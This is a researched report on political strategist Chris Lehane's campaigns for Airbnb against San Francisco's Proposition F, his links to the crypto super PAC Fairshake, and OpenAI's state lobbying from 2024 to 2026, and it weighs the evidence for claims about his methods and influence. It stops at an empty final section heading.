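# Chris Lehane's Airbnb and crypto campaigns as a guide to OpenAI's political strategy

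## Chris Lehane and Airbnb's campaign against Proposition F

Chris Lehane is an American political strategist who has led policy work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since August 2024. Before that he ran public policy at Airbnb, the home-rental platform, and advised the cryptocurrency industry while it built Fairshake, its election-spending network. Journalists and critics often use this record as a guide to how OpenAI will lobby and what to expect from Leading the Future, the pro-AI election network that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund.

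This report uses some terms from American politics and law. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues without naming its donors. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, which appeals to a company that faces different rules in different states.

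The forecast makes three claims that need separate evidence: that Lehane brings the same methods to OpenAI, that Leading the Future copies Fairshake's design, and that the earlier results will recur. Any of these could be true without the others, since a strategist may reuse a method that has stopped working, and a group can copy a design without its creators' help. Lehane's years at Airbnb provide evidence about his methods and their results, but little about whether Leading the Future copies Fairshake, because Airbnb was fighting a city ballot measure through a local campaign committee and had no candidates to support or oppose.

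### Lehane before Airbnb

Lehane worked in the Clinton White House and was then Al Gore's press secretary in the 2000 presidential campaign. According to a Washington Post profile, published in the Daily Herald as *Airbnb's Chris Lehane rewriting Silicon Valley's political playbook*, he orchestrated leaks about Kenneth Starr, the prosecutor investigating President Clinton. In 2001 he moved to California and took on contentious state ballot initiatives, so he knew the kind of fight Airbnb later faced. He also liked stunts. At a news conference against the Keystone oil pipeline, he had organisers break open vials of sludge from an oil spill. He wrote *Masters of Disaster* (2012), a handbook on damage control, with Mark Fabiani and Bill Guttentag.

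*Airbnb appoints former Clinton White House advisor to lead public policy* (Groden, 2015) reported that his clients included the climate activist Tom Steyer, the ride-hailing company Lyft and AT&T. He had also consulted part-time for Airbnb. The Post profile dates his recruitment to May 2015, but Airbnb did not announce his appointment as head of global policy and public affairs until that August. These dates affect how much of the campaign can be credited to him. Airbnb already had a network of 11 advocates, one for each San Francisco district, according to a web page that Ballotpedia's *City of San Francisco Initiative to Restrict Short-Term Rentals, Proposition F* cites as of 4 May 2015. Some of the organising therefore seems to predate him or to date from his first days. Lehane's best-documented roles are as the campaign's public voice and, after the vote, as the man who turned it into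 a programme for other cities.

### What Proposition F would have done

San Francisco banned short-term rentals until February 2015, though it put little effort into enforcing the ban. It then legalised them under a system of registration and hotel tax, and few hosts registered. A coalition called Share Better SF, which brought together housing advocates, neighbourhood groups, property owners and unions, wanted rules that bound the platforms as well as the hosts. Dale Carlson, one of its founders, said the platforms needed "some skin in the game". In July the coalition submitted 15,934 signatures, well over the 9,700 it needed, to put Proposition F on the November ballot. Ballotpedia and the official voter materials it reproduces set out the changes:

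| | City law in autumn 2015 | Proposition F |
|---|---|---|
| Renting while the host is at home | No limit | 75 nights a year |
| Renting while the host is away | 90 nights a year | 75 nights a year |
| "In-law" units (small secondary flats) | Allowed | Banned |
| Hosts' duties to the city | Registration and hotel tax | The same, plus quarterly reports on nights rented |
| Platforms' duties | Tell users the rules | Remove a listing after 75 nights; report quarterly |
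| Who may sue a platform | The city | The city, neighbours within 100 feet and housing nonprofits |

The duty to remove listings would have been the expensive part of Proposition F for a platform. Fines would have run from $250 to $1,000 a day for each unlawful listing, and Airbnb had thousands of listings in the city.

Airbnb's advertising focused instead on the prospect of neighbours suing each other. Lehane warned of "lawsuit vigilantism". But according to the city's digest for voters, people living within 100 feet could already sue a host who broke the law. Proposition F added the right to sue the platform. The San Francisco Chronicle's editorial board objected more narrowly that a neighbour could sue even where the city had found no violation. The board also disliked making such rules by ballot, because only another public vote could amend them.

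Lehane described the measure as the work of the hotel industry. The donor list only partly supports that description. Hotel trade associations gave $74,000, or about 7% of what supporters raised. The hotel workers' union Unite Here and its San Francisco local gave $430,000.

### Airbnb's response

Airbnb organised its own users, outspent its opponents about eight to one, and offered the city tax money and cooperation.

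Airbnb's campaign relied on user mobilisation, in which a company organises its own customers to vote, lobby or testify on its behalf. Lehane said Airbnb had spent $5.6 million of its $8.5 million on organising and communicating with hosts and guests (CNNMoney, 2015). By his count, 1,000 volunteers and an undisclosed number of paid staff knocked on 285,000 doors and held 105,000 conversations with voters. In its victory statement, Airbnb credited the same door-knocking and conversations to "the 138,000 members of the Airbnb community" (Kokalitcheva, 2015). That figure was the total number of its hosts and guests in the city, 138 times the number of volunteers.

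VentureBeat reported that Airbnb looked for advocates in each of the city's 11 districts and had them rally other hosts. The effort then spread to 2,000 small businesses that backed the campaign. Lehane's explanation was that the measure's backers had picked a year with a dull mayoral race, when few people would vote, and that Airbnb used its user base to change who voted. All of these campaign figures come from Airbnb.

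Press accounts of the money differ, mostly on the supporters' side. CapRadio (2015) reported a figure of $300,000 on election night, although filings up to 17 October already totalled $778,488. The San Francisco Ethics Commission's final totals, reproduced by Ballotpedia, show that supporters spent $1.14 million and opponents $9.06 million, almost $8.5 million of it from Airbnb. The gap was far wider on television, where viewers got 100 minutes of commercials against F for every minute in favour, according to BuzzFeed News' *Airbnb Is Beating Regulations On Its Home Turf In San Francisco*.

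Taxes were Airbnb's main concession before the vote. Its hosts and guests were paying about $1 million a month in hotel tax, and in October the company put up billboards suggesting how city departments might spend it, such as by keeping the library open later. Residents found the tone insulting. Airbnb apologised on 22 October and took the billboards down. BuzzFeed News reported that Airbnb's marketing team had approved the advertisements without the campaign's knowledge, so the mistake was apparently not Lehane's.

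The broader offer came on 11 November, eight days after the vote. In its Community Compact, Airbnb pledged to pay hotel and tourist taxes and to keep illegal landlords off the site. The Christian Science Monitor's *Airbnb softens rhetoric, pledges to comply with regulations* described this as close to a complete reversal. The headline of Kokalitcheva (2015), *Airbnb Pledges To Help Protect Long Term Housing. But Will It Work?*, expressed doubt about the pledge. Airbnb had already defeated Proposition F, so the Compact came too late to affect the result and was aimed at other cities. Lehane was still making the offer the next year, when he told the nation's mayors, "Read my lips: We want to pay taxes." Martineau (2019), in *Inside Airbnb's 'Guerrilla War' Against Local Governments*, contrasted that promise with the company's fights with local governments, including Palm Beach County in Florida.

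### The vote, and how much the campaign mattered

On 3 November 2015 voters rejected Proposition F by 111,348 to 88,945, or 55.6% to 44.4%. The widely repeated claim that Airbnb spent $113 or $114 per "no" vote comes from Kokalitcheva's report the morning after the election, which divided $8.4 million by the 73,556 "no" votes counted by then. With the final count, the figure falls to about $76. The measure's supporters spent about $13 per "yes" vote. Many people on each side would have voted the same way without any campaign, so neither figure measures the cost of changing a person's mind.

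The best evidence that the campaign worked comes from two polls by David Binder Research. Proposition F led by 47% to 45% in mid-July, but trailed by 36% to 52% in mid-September, after Airbnb's first television commercials. The shift fits Lehane's account of the campaign.

Voters might have rejected F anyway, though. On 14 July the city's Board of Supervisors passed a milder law that set up an enforcement office, which let opponents argue that the city should give the new rules time to work. The mayor, the lieutenant governor, both local party organisations and the Chronicle all opposed F. On the same ballot, voters rejected a freeze on luxury housing construction in the Mission District, which had nothing to do with Airbnb, by a slightly larger margin. SocketSite (2015) listed the "no" share, in a late but incomplete count, at 57.7% for the freeze and 55.8% for F.

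Proposition F lost by 11 points, after trailing by 16 in the September poll. The difference may be polling error, or the billboards may have hurt Airbnb's campaign. Either way, the last six weeks of a very expensive campaign did not visibly widen its lead. Measuring the effect of the canvassing would require comparing the voters Airbnb's canvassers reached with those they missed, and no published figure does this. The campaign probably helped turn an even race into a comfortable win, but whether F would have passed without it is unknown.

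### The home-sharing clubs

At a press conference the day after the vote, Lehane said that Airbnb's 138,000 local users outnumbered the people who had voted. He was relying on an early count of about 133,000; the final turnout was 203,069, according to the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Poll Worker Post* (2015). He then compared Airbnb's 4 million American hosts and guests with the membership of the National Rifle Association (5.1 million) and the Sierra Club (2.4 million). The comparison is generous to Airbnb, because people join the NRA and pay dues to it, while most of the 4 million had only booked or rented out a room. Fortune (2017) pointed out that guests are also a weaker political force because they usually live in another city or country. Uber could mobilize its local passengers to pressure a city council, while Airbnb had to rely mainly on its hosts.

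To solve that problem, Lehane announced that Airbnb would help set up 100 of the clubs around the world by the end of 2016. He compared them to medieval guilds. According to Time, they would run themselves, with training and dedicated staff from Airbnb. New York got one early in 2016. The Real Deal's *Airbnb set to launch NYC grassroots campaign modeled on SF victory* (2016) traced the plan directly to the fight over Proposition F. By March 2017 there were 114 clubs, and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, was promising 1,000 by the end of 2018.

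The clubs never came near that number. Yates (2021), in *The Airbnb 'Movement' for Deregulation*, put the total at 350 to 400. Yates, a sociologist at the University of Manchester, interviewed 21 former members of Airbnb's policy staff who had worked across 14 countries. They said staff looked for hosts with "good stories", usually people letting a room or their own home, and kept out the professional landlords who accounted for most of the listings. Staff built trust over several meetings, asked for steadily more political work, and edited and rehearsed the stories that hosts would tell officials. Some clubs disagreed with the company in public, and staff counted this as a failure. Airbnb maintained throughout that the clubs were independent.

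Yates published the study with support from the campaigning group Ethical Consumer, and its recommendations lean towards tighter lobbying rules. But the testimony comes from insiders, several of whom thought the practice had brought more people into local politics, or was at least better than ordinary lobbying.

### Defeats after 2015

The win over Proposition F lasted about seven months. On the day voters rejected the measure, one district also elected Aaron Peskin, who had endorsed it, over an incumbent who had opposed it. His victory gave the board's progressive bloc a 6–5 majority. In June 2016 the board unanimously passed an ordinance, co-sponsored by Peskin, that made platforms responsible for unregistered listings. After an August revision, a booking service that took a fee for an unregistered unit committed a misdemeanour and faced a fine of up to $1,000, according to KTVU's *U.S.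 judge declines to block new provision of city law*.

Airbnb and a rival platform, HomeAway, sued San Francisco over the ordinance. On 8 November 2016, James Donato, a federal judge in San Francisco, denied them a preliminary injunction, rejecting their arguments based on free speech and on the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. But ten days later, in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City and County of San Francisco* (2016), he temporarily barred the city from enforcing the ordinance while a question about fair enforcement remained open.

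The settlement followed in May 2017. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement* (2017) lists its terms. Hosts would need a registration number, or a pending application, to post a listing. The platforms would send the city a monthly list of their San Francisco listings and remove any the city found invalid. In return, hosts could register through Airbnb's site, and Lehane said the deal would give them certainty. At the time, the city had 2,100 registered hosts, and Airbnb alone had more than 8,000 listings. CBS News reported that Airbnb's listings had dropped from about 8,900 to just over 4,000 by the January 2018 deadline.

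So Airbnb ended up with the duty it had spent $8.5 million to avoid, a little over two years after voters rejected Proposition F. But the 75-night cap never became law, and hosts still had to live in their homes for only 275 days a year, so they could still rent them out for 90 nights while away.

Airbnb also lost at the ballot box in Jersey City. The city council passed limits on short-term rentals in June 2019, opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and on 5 November voters upheld the limits by 69% to 31%. Airbnb put $4.3 million into the contest and the hotel workers' union put in $1.2 million, according to the New Jersey Election Law Enforcement Commission's *Recent Ballot Question and School Board Elections in Jersey City* (2019). Only 27,631 people voted, so Airbnb's committee spent about $480 for each vote on its side.

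Lehane still headed policy at Airbnb, though nothing in these accounts ties him to running the Jersey City campaign. Its methods also differed somewhat from those used in San Francisco. More than half the money went to television and digital advertising, and $713,911, about 17%, went to field operations. San Francisco's mayor had opposed Proposition F, whereas Jersey City's mayor, Steven Fulop, campaigned for the limits. The mayor's side won both votes, including one in which the other side had more money.

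After Airbnb lost the Jersey City vote, a company spokesman named San Francisco among the cities that he said had regulated short-term rentals sensibly (CBS News, *Jersey City Voters Pass Limits On Airbnb, Short-Term Rentals*). Airbnb had earlier gone to court to stop San Francisco's ordinance. Lehane stayed at the company until February 2022, when he left for a crypto venture fund.

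## Fairshake and the crypto industry's election spending

The crypto fund was Haun Ventures, which Lehane did not name when he announced the move in Axios' *Scoop* (2022). He was its chief strategy officer from March 2022 to April 2024, according to the *Proxy Statement* (2026) of Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange. In an April 2023 article listed on Project Syndicate's *Chris Lehane* page, he and Tomicah Tillemann called on regulators and elected officials to set clear rules for the industry. That year he also became one of the first members of Coinbase's Global Advisory Council, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Blockworks' *Crypto Hiring* reported that he joined Coinbase's board in July 2024 to "provide strategic counsel".

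By then Lehane was already at OpenAI. Coinbase says he started at OpenAI in April 2024, so the date usually given, August, is probably when he took charge of policy.

Lehane still appears to sit on Coinbase's board. Shareholders re-elected him on 16 June 2026 for a term that runs to the 2027 annual meeting, according to Guavy's *Coinbase Shareholders Elect New Board Amid Stability and Continuity*, a machine-written summary of the company's filing. The Block's *Anthony Armstrong, former CFO at Elon Musk's xAI and X, joins Coinbase* (2026) reported that a new director brought the board to ten members in September, which is consistent with all nine directors elected in June remaining. Those nine include Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is one of Fairshake's three main donors, along with Coinbase and the payments company Ripple.

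### Lehane's part in Fairshake

Accounts of Lehane's role in Fairshake range from founder to adviser. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to corporate lobbying, credits him with "spearheading" the network's entry into federal elections in 2023. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* makes the looser claim that he was behind much of Coinbase's political work at the time.

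People other than Lehane publicly launched Fairshake. It registered as a super PAC on 23 March 2023, according to Tech Influence Watch, a spending tracker run by the software engineer and writer Molly White. Chris Dixon, who founded Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, announced it in a blog post, where he argued that crypto had to show it could be a force against the lobbies of big banks and big tech. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, publicly pledged $1 million. Lehane was then working for Haun Ventures, and the biography of him that Coinbase gave its shareholders does not mention Fairshake.

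Lehane's board seat came too late to explain the network's early choices. By July 2024 Fairshake had spent against two of its three best-known targets and had announced that it would go after the third. The evidence shows only that he advised Coinbase while the company was funding Fairshake. He may well have shaped the strategy, but this evidence doesn't show that he started or led the network.

### How the network operated

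Fairshake began with very large donations from a handful of companies. By November 2023 it had spent just over $1.2 million, and Armstrong hoped other firms would help raise $50 million, according to *How a crypto super PAC is trying to swing 2024* (2023). A month later Fortune (2023) reported commitments of $78 million. By May 2024 the total had passed $102 million, according to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United*. Crypto companies supplied almost half of all corporate donations to PACs in the 2024 cycle, according to a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, summarised in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles*.

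The network then split its spending by party between two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. This let the same donors help friendly candidates in both parties' primaries, which decide who wins safe seats. Early beneficiaries included the Republican Tom Emmer and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer. The largest early sum, $126,626, went to promoting Representative Patrick McHenry, who announced soon afterwards that he would not run again.

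Fairshake bought attack ads against unfriendly candidates, and the ads often didn't mention crypto. According to Transformer, one ad campaign called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from the drug and oil industries. A Coinbase employee told Duhigg that the point was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection" rather than to explain crypto.

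The attacks could also influence other legislators. One with no strong view on crypto could watch a colleague lose and decide that opposing the industry was not worth the risk. This required politicians to know about the money, and the industry made sure they did. A person familiar with Fairshake's approach described it as "if you are anti we will tear you apart". In July 2025, while Congress was considering three crypto bills, the network announced that it had $140 million ready for the midterms. White read the timing as a threat to spend against lawmakers who voted no. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, argued that corporations had long rewarded friends and threatened opponents. He thought it was new to raise so much directly from companies and use it so openly to discipline lawmakers.

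### Porter, Bowman and Brown

Fairshake's deterrent effect rests on the defeats of three candidates in 2024. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, $2 million against Jamaal Bowman and $40 million against Sherrod Brown, and all three lost (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*).

Porter, a Democratic congresswoman, was running for the Senate in California, where the top two candidates in the primary advance to the general election regardless of party. She came third, with about half the vote of either candidate ahead of her. The $10 million of advertising against her probably hurt her, but it would have had to move a great many votes to account for a gap that size.

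Bowman, a New York congressman, lost his Democratic primary by a wide margin. His defeat is weak evidence of crypto's power, because the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent several times as much as Fairshake in that race.

Ohio's Senate race is the best case for the claim that Fairshake's spending changed a result. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic incumbent, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was an outspoken critic of crypto. He lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno by less than four points, a margin small enough that Fairshake's $40 million might plausibly have decided the race. But Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, and Brown ran well ahead of his party. Fairshake still claimed credit, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

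The spending can deter other politicians even if it did not decide these races, as long as they believe it did. Armstrong encouraged that belief after the election, saying that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

### The 91% win rate

Fairshake also pointed to a 91% win rate in 2024. White objects that the network spreads small sums across races its candidates would win anyway, to reward loyalty and raise its win rate.

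*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives figures for that year on a different but related list, the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Thirty-two were incumbents. Forecasts gave 82% of the candidates at least a 75% chance of winning, and 27 of them had a chance of 90% or better. If we take the middle of each band and assume even odds for the remaining seven, about 33 of the 39 (85%) would be expected to win. The calculation is rough, and the forecasts may already reflect some of the industry's spending. Still, if Fairshake chose its candidates in a similar way, that choice alone could explain most of its 91% win rate.

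### What the industry got from Congress

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Several of the lawmakers Fairshake had helped elect sat on the committees that drafted it, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*

The industry has not achieved its larger aim, a market-structure law that would settle which federal regulator oversees which crypto assets. The Clarity Act would have divided oversight between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Trump supported the bill, but it failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026 (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026), in a procedural vote of 49 to 50 (Williams, *Trump-Backed Crypto Bill Crashes Into Senate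 Roadblock*, 2026). It expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026). Patrick Witt, a former White House crypto adviser, thinks parts of it could return as separate bills but puts the odds below 50% (Basis Desk, *Patrick Witt*, 2026).

Replacing opponents explains very little of the crypto industry's success in Congress. The GENIUS Act passed the Senate by 68 to 30, and Brown's defeat changed only one of those votes. He would have lost his committee chair even if he had been reelected, because Republicans took the majority. The industry already had support in Congress in November 2023, when Fairshake had barely started spending and crypto firms were close to a House floor vote on a bill they wanted. The 2024 election also brought in a president who supported the industry.

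That leaves goodwill and fear, which are harder to measure. The 68 to 30 vote could mean that many senators had decided not to cross the industry, or simply that they thought stablecoins needed rules. The Clarity Act is a partial test. Largely the same Senate voted on it seven weeks before an election, when Fairshake had more money than in 2025. Fear of the network should have been near its peak, but the bill still fell short. Because the Clarity Act was broader and more contentious, its failure does not rule out that fear helped pass the earlier law. It does mean that the threat was not enough to pass a disputed bill by itself.

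### The 2026 midterms

Fairshake began 2026 with $193 million, including $74 million from its three main donors, according to *Fairshake Has $193 Million for the Midterms* (Daodu, 2026). The biggest test was again Ohio, where Brown was running in a special election against the Republican senator Jon Husted. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported in May that Brown had softened his position on crypto and that Republican strategists worried Fairshake would stay out. But crypto PACs spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms—and came up nearly dry* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Brown won despite the $64 million total, the most the industry had ever spent on one race.

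A Fairshake spokesman gave an industry newsletter a more favorable figure, saying the network had backed the winning side in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how competitive they were, meaning how much their outcome was in doubt beforehand. For November contests, White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it "Toss-up" or "Lean".

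| Count | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, all races | 93 | 86 | 92% |
| White, Fairshake's candidate favoured | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| White, competitive races | 18 | 10 | 56% |

White's two groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, so she and Fairshake nearly agree on the results but disagree about how much the wins show. White, a persistent critic of the industry, wants to know whether the money can change who holds a seat, and the 74 easy wins don't help answer that. She also found that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had gone to candidates who lost.

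Fairshake's figure makes more sense as a count of friendly politicians in office. Spending on a safe incumbent may earn goodwill even if it wins no votes, and the network helped some allies through difficult contests. It spent over $13 million against the independent Dan Osborn in Nebraska, where Senator Pete Ricketts, a member of the Banking Committee, held his seat. In Kentucky, crypto PACs spent nearly $8 million supporting Andy Barr in the Republican Senate primary, and he won in November.

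Democrats did very well nationally, which explains some of the losses, since the network had spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won even though crypto spent about 60% more against him than in 2024, when he lost. The swing between the parties explains both outcomes better than the money does. It cannot explain the Democratic primary in Illinois, where crypto PACs spent about $10 million to stop Juliana Stratton, roughly what Fairshake had spent against Porter. Stratton won the primary and then the Senate seat.

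White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the industry. Its choice of targets may also have weakened the deterrent, since politicians have less reason to move towards the industry if it may spend against them anyway. The targets included Brown, who had moved towards the industry, and Osborn, who had spoken well of crypto. In Alabama, crypto groups opposed Shomari Figures, a Democrat they had helped elect two years earlier, and he kept his seat.

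### How the design differed from Airbnb's

Unlike Airbnb's campaign, which relied on the company's users as well as its money, Fairshake did not need users. Crypto would have struggled to supply them anyway. Public Citizen cited Pew Research Center figures showing that about 17% of Americans had ever used cryptocurrencies and that 75% of those who had heard of them did not trust them. Fairshake avoided this problem by running ads that did not mention crypto.

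Lehane continued to talk about users, telling Duhigg that unions and parties were strong because they could turn out large numbers of voters, and that internet platforms usually have far more users than either has members. Stand With Crypto, rather than the super PAC, was the crypto industry's closest counterpart to Airbnb's host clubs, since it organises crypto owners.

Both efforts relied partly on threat. A person who worked with Lehane at Airbnb told Duhigg that "the goal was intimidation". But Airbnb also changed its own business, whereas Fairshake offered politicians help with their campaigns and no concessions on how crypto companies operate. Fairshake and the other crypto PACs had up to $90 million left after the 2026 elections. By then Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman in 2024, had helped to found Leading the Future.

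## OpenAI's lobbying under Lehane, 2024–2026

The prediction that Lehane would bring his earlier methods to OpenAI dates to Charles Duhigg's October 2024 New Yorker profile. Duhigg treated the Airbnb and crypto campaigns as examples of a new kind of tech politics. Axios quoted his forecast that Silicon Valley would keep using its money "and its giant user base—as a lure and a weapon".

By then, Lehane had been running OpenAI's policy work for about two months. A former employee interviewed for Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* said the profile stunned colleagues who didn't know his history, and remembered thinking, "Why are we employing this guy?" This description of the mood comes from one anonymous person, but Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, including several who admire Lehane, and her article in Transformer is the fullest account of his work at the company.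 Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funded Encode, an AI safety group in conflict with OpenAI. Lapowsky discloses both grants.

Lehane gave his own account the same month in an interview with Albergotti (2024), *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election*. He said he got to know Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, through Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Airbnb, and got in touch to offer advice after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. He praised Altman for asking Congress to regulate AI, and cited the 1996 Telecommunications Act as a model because its backers had wanted to make the United States the centre of the internet economy. Albergotti asked about the descriptions of Lehane's hair and teeth in Duhigg's profile, and Lehane joked about them, but neither man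 discussed whether the profile had described his methods correctly.

### From Makanju to Lehane

Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official and Meta executive, led OpenAI's policy work before Lehane. After ChatGPT's launch, she focused on explaining the technology to policymakers and winning their trust. In May 2023, she sat behind Altman at a Senate hearing where he proposed that the government license companies developing large language models. He has since retreated from that position.

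When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Lehane helped him as a consultant. He then joined the company early in 2024 as vice president of public works, replaced Makanju as head of global policy in August and later became chief global affairs officer. The former employee told Lapowsky that Makanju had not wanted to move. OpenAI declined to comment.

The company became more combative after this, but Lehane's arrival was not the only change. Lapowsky describes the board crisis as a turning point in OpenAI's leadership, strategy and structure, and state legislators were beginning to write bills that would bind the company. Any head of policy might have fought harder in 2025 than Makanju did in 2023. So we can learn little about Lehane by comparing him with Makanju unless there is evidence of what he personally did.

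### SB 1047 and the subpoenas

Lehane's part in the first big fight, over California's SB 1047, is mostly inferred. The AI safety bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in 2024. OpenAI opposed it and reportedly paused the expansion of its San Francisco offices while it urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did. The company would not comment on the offices. Some of its researchers thought the bill fairly mild and signed an open letter supporting it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff they were free to do so.

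OpenAI says it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane took charge of policy. If so, the company began fighting regulation while Makanju still led the team, though Lehane already worked there. That timing does not apply to the push for a veto, because Newsom was still deciding in September, and Lehane was in charge by then.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit. Encode filed a brief opposing the plan in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an estranged co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI responded by subpoenaing the leaders of several nonprofits. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. It demanded his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that Encode supported. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate the bill's advocates and denied that Musk funded Encode. The only link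 between Musk and Encode that Lapowsky reports is an indirect one, through money Musk once gave to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI flatly denies that Lehane was behind the subpoenas.

OpenAI told Lapowsky that its lawyers handle such requests, and Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". The case for suspecting Lehane's involvement rests on the subpoenas' resemblance to tactics he has recommended and used. In a talk at Amherst College, he argued that anyone under attack should expose who is behind it and what they stand to gain. He agreed when his interviewer put it as "You fight back and you make it hurt". He had followed the same advice in 2015, when he called Proposition F the work of the hotel industry. But OpenAI was in court against Musk, so it had reason to check whether he was funding its critics, regardless of who ran its policy team.

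It is also unclear whether Lehane had a role in OpenAI's response to the lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. The family alleges that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI's lawyers asked for the extended family's mental health records and for guest lists from his memorial. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, thought some of the questions read like opposition research, which Lehane used to do. Edelson said he had no evidence that Lehane was involved, and OpenAI says he was not.

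### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, Lehane sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to count a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it already had a federal agreement. Under Lehane's proposal, the company could have met California's requirements through commitments it had already made.

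Lehane also wrote a LinkedIn post that year about a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reads the post as strongly suggesting that OpenAI favoured the moratorium. Lehane worded it more carefully, supporting "a strong, national approach" and saying the company would take direction from Congress on how to get there.

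SB 53, which became law that autumn, requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Lehane got a narrower version of what he had asked for. A company can comply through a federal standard, but only one that the state has designated as substantially equivalent (Dharia and Borgia, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53". Calvin, who says the company had consistently tried to weaken the bill, wrote on LinkedIn that he laughed out loud when he saw the post.

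New York's legislature passed its own frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote it into a less strict version resembling SB 53, which she signed in December 2025. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had wanted both states' laws to require independent audits, but neither does. Lehane wrote that regulating AI was "a game of chess, not checkers" and praised Hochul for harmonising the two laws.

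Lehane told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that he and his colleagues had been especially successful at shaping the California and New York laws through the governors, who worried about losing business from AI. The interview documents his involvement, but lobbyists have reason to overstate their influence. Newsom's spokesperson said it was false to suggest that one company had engineered the governor's decisions. Hochul's office did not respond.

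### The child-safety ballot measure

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill on chatbots and children. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill and that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it. Common Sense also proposed a ballot measure that autumn, and OpenAI responded with its own. Each was written so that the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely restated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from some AI systems. Common Sense called OpenAI's measure a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo".

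On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to establish users' ages, banned advertising targeted at children and stopped companies from sharing children's data without parental consent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson told Lapowsky that Lehane had led the decision to file the competing measure, that urgency about protecting children had driven it, and that the merged text was what the company had set out to achieve. Whatever the motive, the rival filing gave Common Sense a strong reason to negotiate, because the alternative was an expensive contest between two measures that voters might confuse. Lehane knew the initiative process well from his years working on California ballot measures. He had also known Common Sense's chief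 executive, Jim Steyer, for years and had worked for Steyer's brother Tom.

Other child-safety groups remained opposed. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI in March to withdraw the measure fully. The coalition objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. A critic told LAist that changing the rules after voters approved them would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which could make it hard to respond to new dangers.

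On 10 September 2026, before the November election, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and companies can face liability for failing to act (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law looks tougher, at least on liability, than the ballot measure as its critics described it.

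OpenAI endorsed the bill in a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026). Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy and Newsom's former chief of staff, had handled the talks with the bill's sponsors. People familiar with the talks told Forlini that the discussions sometimes became heated. OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been just as involved.

### Illinois and "reverse federalism"

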